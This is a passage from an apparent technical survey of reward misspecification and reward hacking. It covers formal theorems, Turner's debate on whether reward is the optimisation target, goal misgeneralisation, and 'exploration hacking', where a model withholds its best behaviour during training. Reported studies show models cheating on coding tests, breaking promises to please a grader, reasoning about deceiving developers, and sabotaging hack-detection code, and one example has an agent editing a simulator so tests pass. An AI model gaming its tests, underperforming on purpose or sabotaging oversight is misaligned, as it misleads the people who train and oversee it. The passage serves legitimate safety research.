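MONA depends on an overseer who can judge each action. If designers want a system to cure a disease by a method nobody has thought of, they have to reward the outcome instead, usually before they know which outcomes the system will be able to reach. Such a reward has to contain enough information about people's preferences to pick out good outcomes, and cover enough of what they value. Several theorems describe what happens when a reward fails to meet either requirement.

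### Two baselines and a threshold

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could therefore reduce outages by loosening the limits, and edit the simulator so the tests still pass. This would make a catastrophic blackout much more likely. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but the paper argues there are too many such tricks to forbid in advance.

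In its model, a policy leads to an outcome, and the true reward, between −1 and 1, depends only on that outcome. The agent knows exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest proxy return. The paper compares this agent with two baselines:

- $V_0$ is the best average true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or about people's preferences. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. It is useless, but it does little damage.
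- $\bar V$ is the best average true reward of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce very strange images.

An average true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$ counts as catastrophic. The threshold can be anywhere from $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. So a catastrophe is always worse than what an untrained system would achieve. The paper assumes, rather than proves, that $V_0$ is much higher than $\bar V$, and supports this with informal examples like the robot.

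### How many bits a safe reward needs

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. Let $p$ be the largest attainability of any single outcome, averaged over the environments that the agent might face. If the agent avoids catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

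bits of information about the true reward, where

$$D(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$.

Suppose each outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and 1 in 1,000, chosen at random, is safe. The outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups, and the environment lets the agent reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. An untrained policy produces a safe outcome 95% of the time, and the designer wants the trained agent to do so at least 90% of the time.

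The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the group it can reach, so the designer must ensure that this outcome is safe in about 90% of the million groups. Making it safe with probability 0.9 instead of 0.001 takes at least $D(0.9\,\|\,0.001) \approx 8.5$ bits per group. Since rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least 8.5 million bits. The $\bar\sigma$ term allows for negative rewards, so it isn't needed here. The general proof is similar, with $1/p$ in place of the number of groups.

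That is about one megabyte. A human choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million choices, which is expensive but possible. The paper's figure for the coding agent is far larger, because it assumes that a full record of what the agent will observe takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of such records as a contingency plan.

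But $D$ depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. For $D$ to reach a terabyte, a random record would have to be about as unlikely to be safe as eight trillion coin tosses are to all land heads. Safe records might be that rare, since most possible records of that length are random noise. But a short program could exclude noise, and it fails to help here only because rewards are assumed to be independent.

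The paper's second theorem relaxes that assumption. It divides the outcomes into known cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound is the same except that $p$ is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell. The paper argues that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be similarly attainable. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

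The conclusion depends heavily on that extreme case. Suppose instead that each cell contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given cell 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 8.5 million bits to about 13. For the coding agent, this second case seems closer to the truth. Two records that differ only in what a user typed may be equally good, but the agent can reach at most one of them, because at most one matches what the user will type. A cell that contains many such records is therefore much easier to reach than any one of them.

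### What the bound assumes about the designer

Nearly all of the 8.5 million bits concern groups that turn out to be out of reach. If the designer could wait until the agent knew which group it could reach, roughly ten bits would identify a safe outcome in it. But the theorem assumes the designer writes the reward once, without learning anything about the environment. The paper recognises this limitation and suggests updating the reward during use. People could give feedback on what they see, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Like Silver and Sutton's plan, both methods depend on people recognising bad outcomes in time.

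The paper also suggests that the agent could use its environment to learn what people want. The theorem rules this out with another premise, that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. Real environments contain a lot of evidence about preferences. For example, people lock doors and fence gardens to make outcomes they don't want harder to reach.

Finally, the reward must depend only on outcomes, or the theorem would be false. A reward of 1 for following one particular untrained policy, and 0 for anything else, contains no information about preferences but gives the agent an average true reward of $V_0$, which is not catastrophic. That agent is no more useful than an untrained one. Imitation and MONA's approval are more useful ways to reward actions directly, but neither suits the systems that developers want most, which find good methods that people wouldn't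 recognise as good.

### Limiting capability

If the reward can't carry enough information, designers can limit how strongly the agent optimises it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models this with a KL penalty for moving away from a random choice among the best untrained policies, where a stronger penalty means less optimisation pressure.

Suppose there are 1,000 such policies, which look equally good in advance. In the actual environment, 500 are worth 0, 499 are worth 1 and one is worth −1. The proxy gives them 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so it is right about every policy except the disastrous one. The agent reweights the policies by $e^{\text{pressure}\,\times\,\text{proxy return}}$, as under the KL penalty in the chatbot example:

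| Pressure | Chance of the disastrous policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 98% | −0.96 |

The paper calls this pattern Goldilocks' Law. It proves that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than $V_0$. The theorem assumes only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

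The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple $\eta$ of the true reward plus independent random noise. When the pressure is close to zero, the average true reward rises at a rate of $\eta$ times the variance of true reward among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so small enough pressure must help.

The improvement may be very small. If there are two starting policies, worth 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is 0.01, a pressure of 0.1 raises the average from 0.5 to about 0.50025. The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is suitable. If the designer's errors tend to favour worse policies, even the slightest pressure can make things worse. The chi-squared bound described earlier gives a guarantee for a particular proxy, but only if the designer knows that proxy's correlation with the true reward.

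In the table, a pressure of 3 produces a large improvement instead of the disaster at 10. But the proxy return rises throughout, from 0.5 to almost 2, so a designer who looked only at the proxy would choose 10.

### Employees with several tasks

Economists have studied a related problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure well. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each one. The employer sees noisy measurements and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on them. The best contract maximises

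$$\text{benefit to the employer} - \text{cost of effort} - \tfrac12\, r \times \text{variance of pay},$$

where $r$ measures the employee's dislike of risk, and the employee responds to the contract by choosing the effort that suits them best.

In the case they mainly study, the employee's cost depends only on total effort. A bigger bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others, so the best bonus for a task can be zero even if the employer can measure that task well. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests covered. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

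A fixed wage works only if employees do a reasonable amount of useful work without a bonus, as teachers might if they like teaching. Reinforcement learning has no exact equivalent, since a system that always receives the same reward learns nothing from it. The closest equivalent is to leave a trusted policy as it is, without further training. A smaller bonus is more like penalizing the system for moving away from that policy.

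Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend two measures that don't involve pay. An employer can restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured work, such as by forbidding staff to do private business during office hours. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. Developers could similarly train one system on what tests can measure and leave the other work to people or to a system without that training, if the work can be separated.

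### What happens to features left out of a reward

A powerful system might use up whatever its reward leaves out, whereas an employee who neglects a task at worst leaves it undone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves when this makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. In its model, people care about $L$ features of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designer gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on fewer than $L$ features, and the robot keeps raising that reward towards its maximum.

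Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, optimisation might go like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
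|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile because giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for a lot more revenue, but later it stops being worthwhile. Diversity stops falling at zero because, under this constraint, reducing it further would use up resources instead of freeing them.

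True utility can fall without limit if the robot can keep gaining by making an omitted feature worse. Among all possible states with at least a given level of true utility, however low, one has the highest proxy value. If the robot slightly reduces an omitted feature in that state and spends the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes, the new state has a higher proxy value than any state at or above the given level. A robot that gets close enough to the maximum of the proxy must therefore fall below that level.

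The argument needs two conditions. First, the omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, which it couldn't in the example. Second, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be bounded. Otherwise, there may be no state with the highest proxy value. This second condition means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. It would fail if people valued diversity and revenue equally and the robot could always exchange a unit of one for a unit of the other. The robot could then go on trading forever without doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think harm is more typical, because people usually value an extra unit of something less as they get more of it, while each extra unit tends to take more resources to produce.

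A reward can also fail to secure something it includes. Marklund and colleagues' therapist never cured anyone, although its reward included cures. In this model, the direct remedy for omissions is to require the robot to keep every omitted feature exactly as it found it. If the proxy also measures the included features correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot must preserve features that nobody has listed.

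Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This doesn't work against a completely careless robot, which might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot never wastes resources. The designer should then reward the features for which an extra unit of resources currently adds the most utility, which at the start of the example are revenue and engagement. When all four features reach 5, an extra unit adds the same utility whichever feature it goes to, and the designer should stop.

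This procedure always improves true utility if the steps are small enough. If the designer can also make the robot preserve omitted features, a version of it reaches the best possible state. Both guarantees require that the designer knows how much each feature currently matters and can react before the robot has changed the world much, and that the robot doesn't interfere with the updates.

### Whether hacking is inevitable

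A recent paper makes a much broader claim. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is unavoidable under any method of training or evaluation, given five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation measures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
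4. The agent has limited effort to spend.
5. If the agent has $T$ tools, its work has at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions of quality, where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

Their main theorem uses the first four. It also needs an assumption that isn't among them, about how the agent divides its effort. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures it,}\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if not,}\end{cases}$$

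where $w_i$ is the quality's true value, $r_i > 0$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. The rest of the agent's motivation comes from the designer's real goal. Each quality improves with the effort spent on it, but with diminishing returns.

Suppose two qualities each have a true value of 1, but the evaluation measures only one of them, also with a weight of 1. The agent has 100 units of effort, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The measured quality then has a weight of $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, and the unmeasured one has a weight of 0.2. With square-root returns, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights:

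| | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Agent's division | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |

Wang and Huang prove that in general the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and always achieves less total value than it could have. The evaluation adds weight to every measured quality and none to the others, so the agent's weights are out of proportion to the true ones. With diminishing returns, only one division of effort is best, and weights in different proportions lead the agent to a different division.

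The assumption about weights therefore already contains most of the conclusion. The paper credits Holmstrom and Milgrom with the central idea. It is meant to add predictions about particular systems, since developers can inspect a reward model and calculate how strongly it rewards each quality. But it wrongly predicts that a measured quality receives too much effort only if its weight in the evaluation is higher than its true value. In the example the two are equal, yet the quality receives 96 units instead of 50, because effort depends on how a quality's weight compares with the weights of the others. With a weight of 0.5 it would still receive 90.

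The theorem also shows only that regret is above zero, which needn't mean harm. Suppose the agent used only 40 units of effort before training, divided equally. Its total value was then 8.9, so training raised it to 11.8 despite the distortion. By the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, with the agent before training as the reference, this isn't reward hacking. No agent in this model can do worse than one that does nothing, because no quality can fall below zero. The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can represent serious harm, but proving that harm occurs requires extra conditions.

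The axiom of finite evaluation is also less secure than it looks. Suppose that after the agent has finished, the evaluator tosses a coin to choose which of the two qualities to check, then doubles that quality's weight. Each evaluation still measures only one quality, but both have an average weight of 1, so an agent that maximises its expected reward divides its effort equally and achieves the full 14.1. If coverage is counted over many evaluations, the audit covers both qualities and the theorem doesn't apply.

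Random audits work only if someone can measure each quality with enough effort and the agent cannot predict which one the evaluator will check. Rare checks also slow learning by making rewards noisier. If each audit covers 1% of the qualities, the rewards must be multiplied by 100 to keep the average the same.

### More tools and more to evaluate

The fifth axiom concerns agents with many tools, such as a browser, a calendar and a payment system. Each tool can work well or badly, and so can each pair of tools. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to evaluate, and 100 give at least 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that the share of qualities evaluated approaches zero as the number of tools grows, if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of that number.

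They think this condition nearly always holds, since adding a tool takes about the same effort each time, but testing it with every existing tool takes more and more. That seems plausible if every pair needs its own test, but less convincing if one test can exercise many tools together or if most pairs never interact in practice.

They respond that a single score for a whole task measures only one dimension, no matter how sophisticated the evaluator is. This confuses the number of scores with the number of qualities that affect a score. In their own model, the designer's true goal is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluator that reported this number would leave no distortion. Real evaluators make mistakes, but giving a single score doesn't mean they consider only one quality.

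Wang and Huang then conclude that hacking gets worse without limit as the number of tools grows. They infer this from the falling share of qualities that are measured, but their main theorem doesn't show that a smaller share means more distortion. If the evaluation in the two-quality example measured neither quality, both would have a weight of 0.2, and the agent would divide its effort equally between them.

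The same thing happens with many tools. Suppose all pairs interact, all qualities are equally valuable, and the developer can afford to measure 10 qualities per tool. If the evaluation measures a share $k$ of the qualities, with the other numbers as before, the agent achieves a fraction

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8k}{\sqrt{0.04 + 0.96k}}$$

of the best possible value. The table also shows the loss if the developer increases the weight of each measured quality to $1/k$, so that the total evaluation weight always equals the total true value:

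| Tools | Share of qualities measured | Loss with fixed weights | Loss with increased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 25% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 11% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 94% |

The loss eventually shrinks if the weights are fixed, because the evaluation becomes a minor influence on an agent that otherwise pursues the designer's real goal. If the weights are increased, the loss keeps growing, as Wang and Huang predict. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further assumption about how strongly the remaining measurements influence behaviour. Their suggested experiment would help to test this assumption by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and checking the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

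The discussion so far treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. An agent with little effort to spend gains more by producing better work, but as those gains diminish, it may gain more by interfering with the evaluation. They also conjecture that people could then be worse off with a more capable agent.

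They don't claim to have proved either conjecture. Their partial argument assumes that interference becomes more rewarding as the agent becomes more capable, and they haven't shown that once interference is the more rewarding option, it stays that way. Both conjectures also assume that evaluation never improves as agents become more capable, which could be false if developers use more capable systems to help evaluate them.

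## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Wang and Huang's model assumes that the agent puts its effort wherever the evaluation rewards it. Many of the other theorems make the stronger assumption that training ends with the policy that has the highest proxy return. But a training algorithm runs the system, scores its behaviour, and slightly adjusts its parameters, without comparing all possible policies. Researchers disagree about how often this process produces a maximiser, and about whether the resulting systems pursue reward at all.

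### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that many researchers misunderstand what a reward does. In the kind of training he considers, a reward changes a system's parameters so that certain actions become more likely in similar situations, but it doesn't give the system a goal. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens the computations that led the robot to the bin, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If none of those computations involved the button, the robot hasn't learned to pursue button presses.

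A robot trained on a hackable reward does not necessarily learn to hack it, because training reinforces only strategies that the robot tries. Suppose that the robot earns 1 point for tidying and would earn 100 for pressing its own button, but its initial policy presses the button only once in a billion episodes. The policy with the highest return always presses the button, but the robot has only a 0.1% chance of pressing it even once in a million episodes of training. If it never does, the 100 points never affect its parameters, and it learns to tidy.

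The idealised gradient training in earlier sections does not show this, because it includes every action with a nonzero probability. Even there, rare strategies become likely only slowly. With two actions and the adjustable scores described earlier, the time the better action needs to reach even odds is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. Starting at one in a million takes about 1,000 times as long as starting at one in 1,000.

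Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm reaches the best policy, but Turner thinks their conditions fail in the real world. For example, a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He adds that if such guarantees applied to people, they would inevitably learn to cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

One objection is that developers keep the systems that score well, and so select for systems that seek reward. Turner replies that this process selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selection alone therefore doesn't prove that a system will seek reward, though reward-seeking could still be likely.

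Turner concludes that designers should study what kinds of thinking each reward reinforces instead of looking for rewards that are safe to maximise. That goes further than his argument supports, because a system can exploit a bad reward without wanting reward. A program that just returns the answers its tests expect is a hack, whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. In a later post, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts that models often find unintended solutions like this, but says his essay was about systems that value the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence that current models don't, he cites an experiment in which, by his count, Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

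### Exploration, prior knowledge and planning

The argument about untried strategies weakens the longer training runs. In a billion episodes, the robot has a 63% chance of pressing the button at least once. Developers often add random exploration too, and if that raises the chance to one in 100,000 per episode, a million episodes will include about ten presses. Turner would keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. He expects that by then a robot that cares about tidying will leave the button alone, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about the button instead. Developers can practically keep a button out of reach, but a coding system encounters its flawed tests on every task.

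A system doesn't need unusual exploration to find a flaw in its reward if its ordinary attempts already expose it. Suppose 10% of a system's programs are wrong but pass the tests. Each one earns full reward, so training strengthens whatever produced it. A system that aims to pass the tests will then earn more reward than one that aims to write correct programs.

Language models learn about graders and rewards from pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner originally thought that a system would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it knew what reward was, but he withdraws that argument in his later post because of what models learn in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can therefore reinforce thoughts about what the tests will check right from the start.

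Working out what the grader will accept may also be useful on more tasks than any other habit. If training covers 100 kinds of task, it can help with all 100, while a habit that suits only one kind earns reward only on that kind. Turner himself raised this possibility in 2022, but pointed out that broad training selects equally for systems that simply do what the tasks reward.

A system that plans can choose a strategy it has never tried. Suppose the robot has watched a person press the button after each tidy room, and has learned a model that predicts its reward. If the model predicts that pressing the button also brings reward, the robot will press it at the first opportunity. Cohen and colleagues' argument about the camera and Byrnes's warnings about grounded rewards both concern planners like this. In a note added in 2023, Turner says that his essay addresses "model-free" methods, which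 adjust the policy without learning a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, an idealised planner that no computer can run, maximises reward by design, but doubts that real training comes close to it.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, says the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. Knowing the type of algorithm probably isn't enough to tell whether a trained system pursues its reward, since model-free training could produce a network that plans internally, and a planner could pursue something other than its reward.

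### Three goals with the same training record

Even with a perfect reward, training can produce a system with the wrong goal. Suppose the tidying robot's reward matches exactly what its designers want: 1 for each toy in the toy box, −1 for anything else in the box, and 0 otherwise. A tablet computes the reward and shows the total. In every training home the toys are red, nothing else is red, and the tablet is locked. The robot then moves to a home with a blue toy, a red purse and an unlocked tablet.

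| Goal | Reward per toy in training | Action in the new home | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toys in the box | 1 | Puts the toy in the box | 1 |
| Put red things in the box | 1 | Puts the purse in the box | −1 |
| Raise the number on the tablet | 1 | Types in a large number | 0 |

All three goals lead to the same actions and rewards in training, so no one can tell from the training record which one the robot has. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The agent that ran past the coin is the standard example.

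*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the general problem. Training data determine behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree there but differ elsewhere. Which one a system learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies towards some solutions over others that come from its architecture, its training algorithm and the order of its data. For example, if the toys in training are always red, small and plastic, and nothing else in the homes is any of these, then 15 goals fit the data by requiring some combination of "toy", "red", "small" and "plastic", though the designers want only one of them.

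Adding blue toys and red purses to the training homes would rule out the goal of collecting red things, but not the goal of raising the number. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that a system that correctly anticipates its grader gets high reward, so training has nothing to penalise. Unlocking the tablet during training would make matters worse, because typing in a number would earn more than tidying. Resetting the number to 0 whenever the trainers caught the robot typing one in could fail because it would penalise only getting caught, as Byrnes argues about lying.

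### Withholding behaviour during training

A system can also influence which of its behaviours training reinforces. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term exploration hacking for an agent withholding its best answer so that further training won't change its behaviour.

Suppose the robot can tidy a room in ten minutes but always takes an hour, because it expects that working faster would lead to training that changes its goals. The designers' reward favours speed, but it can't reinforce fast runs because none occur. Turner's point about untried strategies applies here too, but in this case the untried strategy is the one the designers want.

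Exploration hacking is a problem even if every policy with the highest reward is safe, because training may never reach one of those policies. UK AISI gives the example of a debate in which one AI system is supposed to point out flaws in another's argument. If the first system finds a flaw but doesn't report it, the judge may accept a false conclusion.

To succeed at exploration hacking, a system has to recognise that it is in training, know which behaviour training would reinforce, and avoid that behaviour almost every time. If it slips once in 1,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts contain about 100 examples of the behaviour for training to reinforce. Extra random exploration might cause such slips, and UK AISI asks whether developers could use it without making learning much slower. The institute also lists it as an open question whether exploration hacking happens in practice.

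### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through documents added to its training or through its instructions, and trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half of its responses. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

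The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that described hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misaligned behaviour fell by 75–90%. They argue that a model learns to associate itself with other kinds of bad behaviour when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Højmark and colleagues regard this method, inoculation prompting, as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behaviour.

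The comparison supports part of Turner's argument. The reward was the same and the model hacked in both cases, but the resulting systems behaved very differently elsewhere, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the reward alone. The study doesn't establish that the model was pursuing reward. A system trying to keep hacking might sabotage a detector, but so might one imitating the misbehaving AIs in its pretraining text.

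In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns before it starts to hack often. They trained open models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true measure. The proxy also had three known loopholes. In their main results, the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the programs were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80% of the proxy tests but fewer than 10% of the complete ones.

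Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same finished programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program could get through. Two other AI models scored the answers. Each ability passed the researchers' threshold before hacking became common:

| What the model did | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judged whether programs were correct | 27 |
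| Predicted whether the tests would accept them | 47 |
| Explained how wrong programs could pass | 103 |
| Hacked in at least 25% of its own programs | 164 |

A combined score for the three abilities helped predict later hacking. Versions of the model that scored high but hacked less than 5% of the time were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that scored low but already hacked 15–30% of the time reached only 25%.

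At step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its combined score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This suggests that the better reward suppressed the hacking without removing the model's knowledge of how to do it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the model had had much more programming practice the second time. A fairer comparison would use a model that had trained for equally long but never hacked.

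Beigi and colleagues also removed the patterns linked to the three abilities from the model's internal activity. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding tasks with no test program to exploit fell only from 61% to 59%. This is evidence that the model used the knowledge to hack, although the removal also increased ordinary failures. But the score measures knowledge rather than motive, so a security engineer who would never cheat would also do well on the questions.

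The model's reasoning about the hacks changed too. At step 40, it defended 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended only 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In an example from training, the model used a loophole at step 40 believing its answer was correct, and by step 140 used the same loophole knowing the answer was wrong. At least in this example, the hack came before any intention to cheat, which is consistent with Turner's account of reinforcement.

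### Following the grader

Højmark and colleagues come closer to measuring motive. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewarded completing tasks regardless of the consequences, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

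The opposition matters because, if the documents described only the grader's preferences, an obedient model might assume that its users shared them and follow the grader for the users' sake.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a coding task where keeping the promise meant failing. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

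| Version | Broke promise if grader wanted completion | Broke promise if grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar trend for choices unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

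The method also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hack tests. On one choice of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before it had learned to hack and 86 points after. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so training on a narrow kind of cheating seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

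Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Their method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further training. Both models would behave the same way under supervision, but the second would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it.

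The promise-breaking result has another explanation. The grader supposedly preferred task completion, so a model that cared only about completing tasks might take the documents as evidence of what counted as success. A commenter on Turner's later post describes o3 in roughly this way. In the commenter's view, o3 "wants" to solve the task, where solving it means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. The commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. This explanation fits the quotation-mark result less well, because quotation marks don't affect whether a program works.

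Turner has said he would be proved wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that met two conditions. More than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, it would have to choose reward without completing the task, and it would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 results don't meet this standard, because the models followed the grader's supposed preferences but didn't try to change its scores. In one transcript that comes close to the first condition, a user asked for an odd number, but the model noticed that the grader rewarded even ones and chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

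### Which results need a maximiser

Some of the earlier theorems apply even if training never produces a maximiser or a system that pursues reward. If policies at or above a given level of true return can reach only a certain proxy return, any process that pushes the proxy return higher must end below that level of true return, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof.

In the first tidying example, thorough tidying has a proxy return of 7, and only two of the four policies, binning and hiding, have higher ones. Any training method that raises the proxy return above 7 therefore ends with a true return of at most 6 instead of 8, regardless of the robot's goal.

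The main negative results require different things of training:

| Result | What training must do |
|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues: a non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward reverses some pair of policies | Nothing, because the result concerns the set of policies |
| Everitt and colleagues: no policy does well in the worst case if any corruption is possible | Nothing, because the result covers every policy |
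| Jain and colleagues: choosing from scored samples has unavoidable regret in the worst case | Nothing beyond sampling and scoring |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: true utility can fall without limit | Push the proxy close enough to its maximum |
| Fluri and colleagues: an accurate reward model can lead to high regret | Find the best policy under the learned reward, with or without a penalty |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*: a safe reward needs many bits | Find the policy with the highest proxy return |
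| Cohen and colleagues: the agent takes control of its reward | Produce a capable planner that seeks reward |

Turner's argument weakens the last three rows most. The theorems of Fluri and colleagues and of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* apply whether or not a system wants reward, but only if training finds a particular policy. If that policy depends on a strategy the system never tries during training, the theorem may describe a system that nobody builds. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion also depends on the system's motive.

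Guarantees about the policy with the highest return may not apply to the trained system. With a perfect reward, that policy has no regret, but exploration hacking could stop training from finding it. Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem, in which a system can get the best possible return in training and still do badly in a new environment.

So far, the evidence for effective selection is better than the evidence for maximisation. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained still failed some proxy tests at the end of training, so it was not a maximiser, but its true pass rate had collapsed.

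## Whether a trained system can be checked for reward hacking

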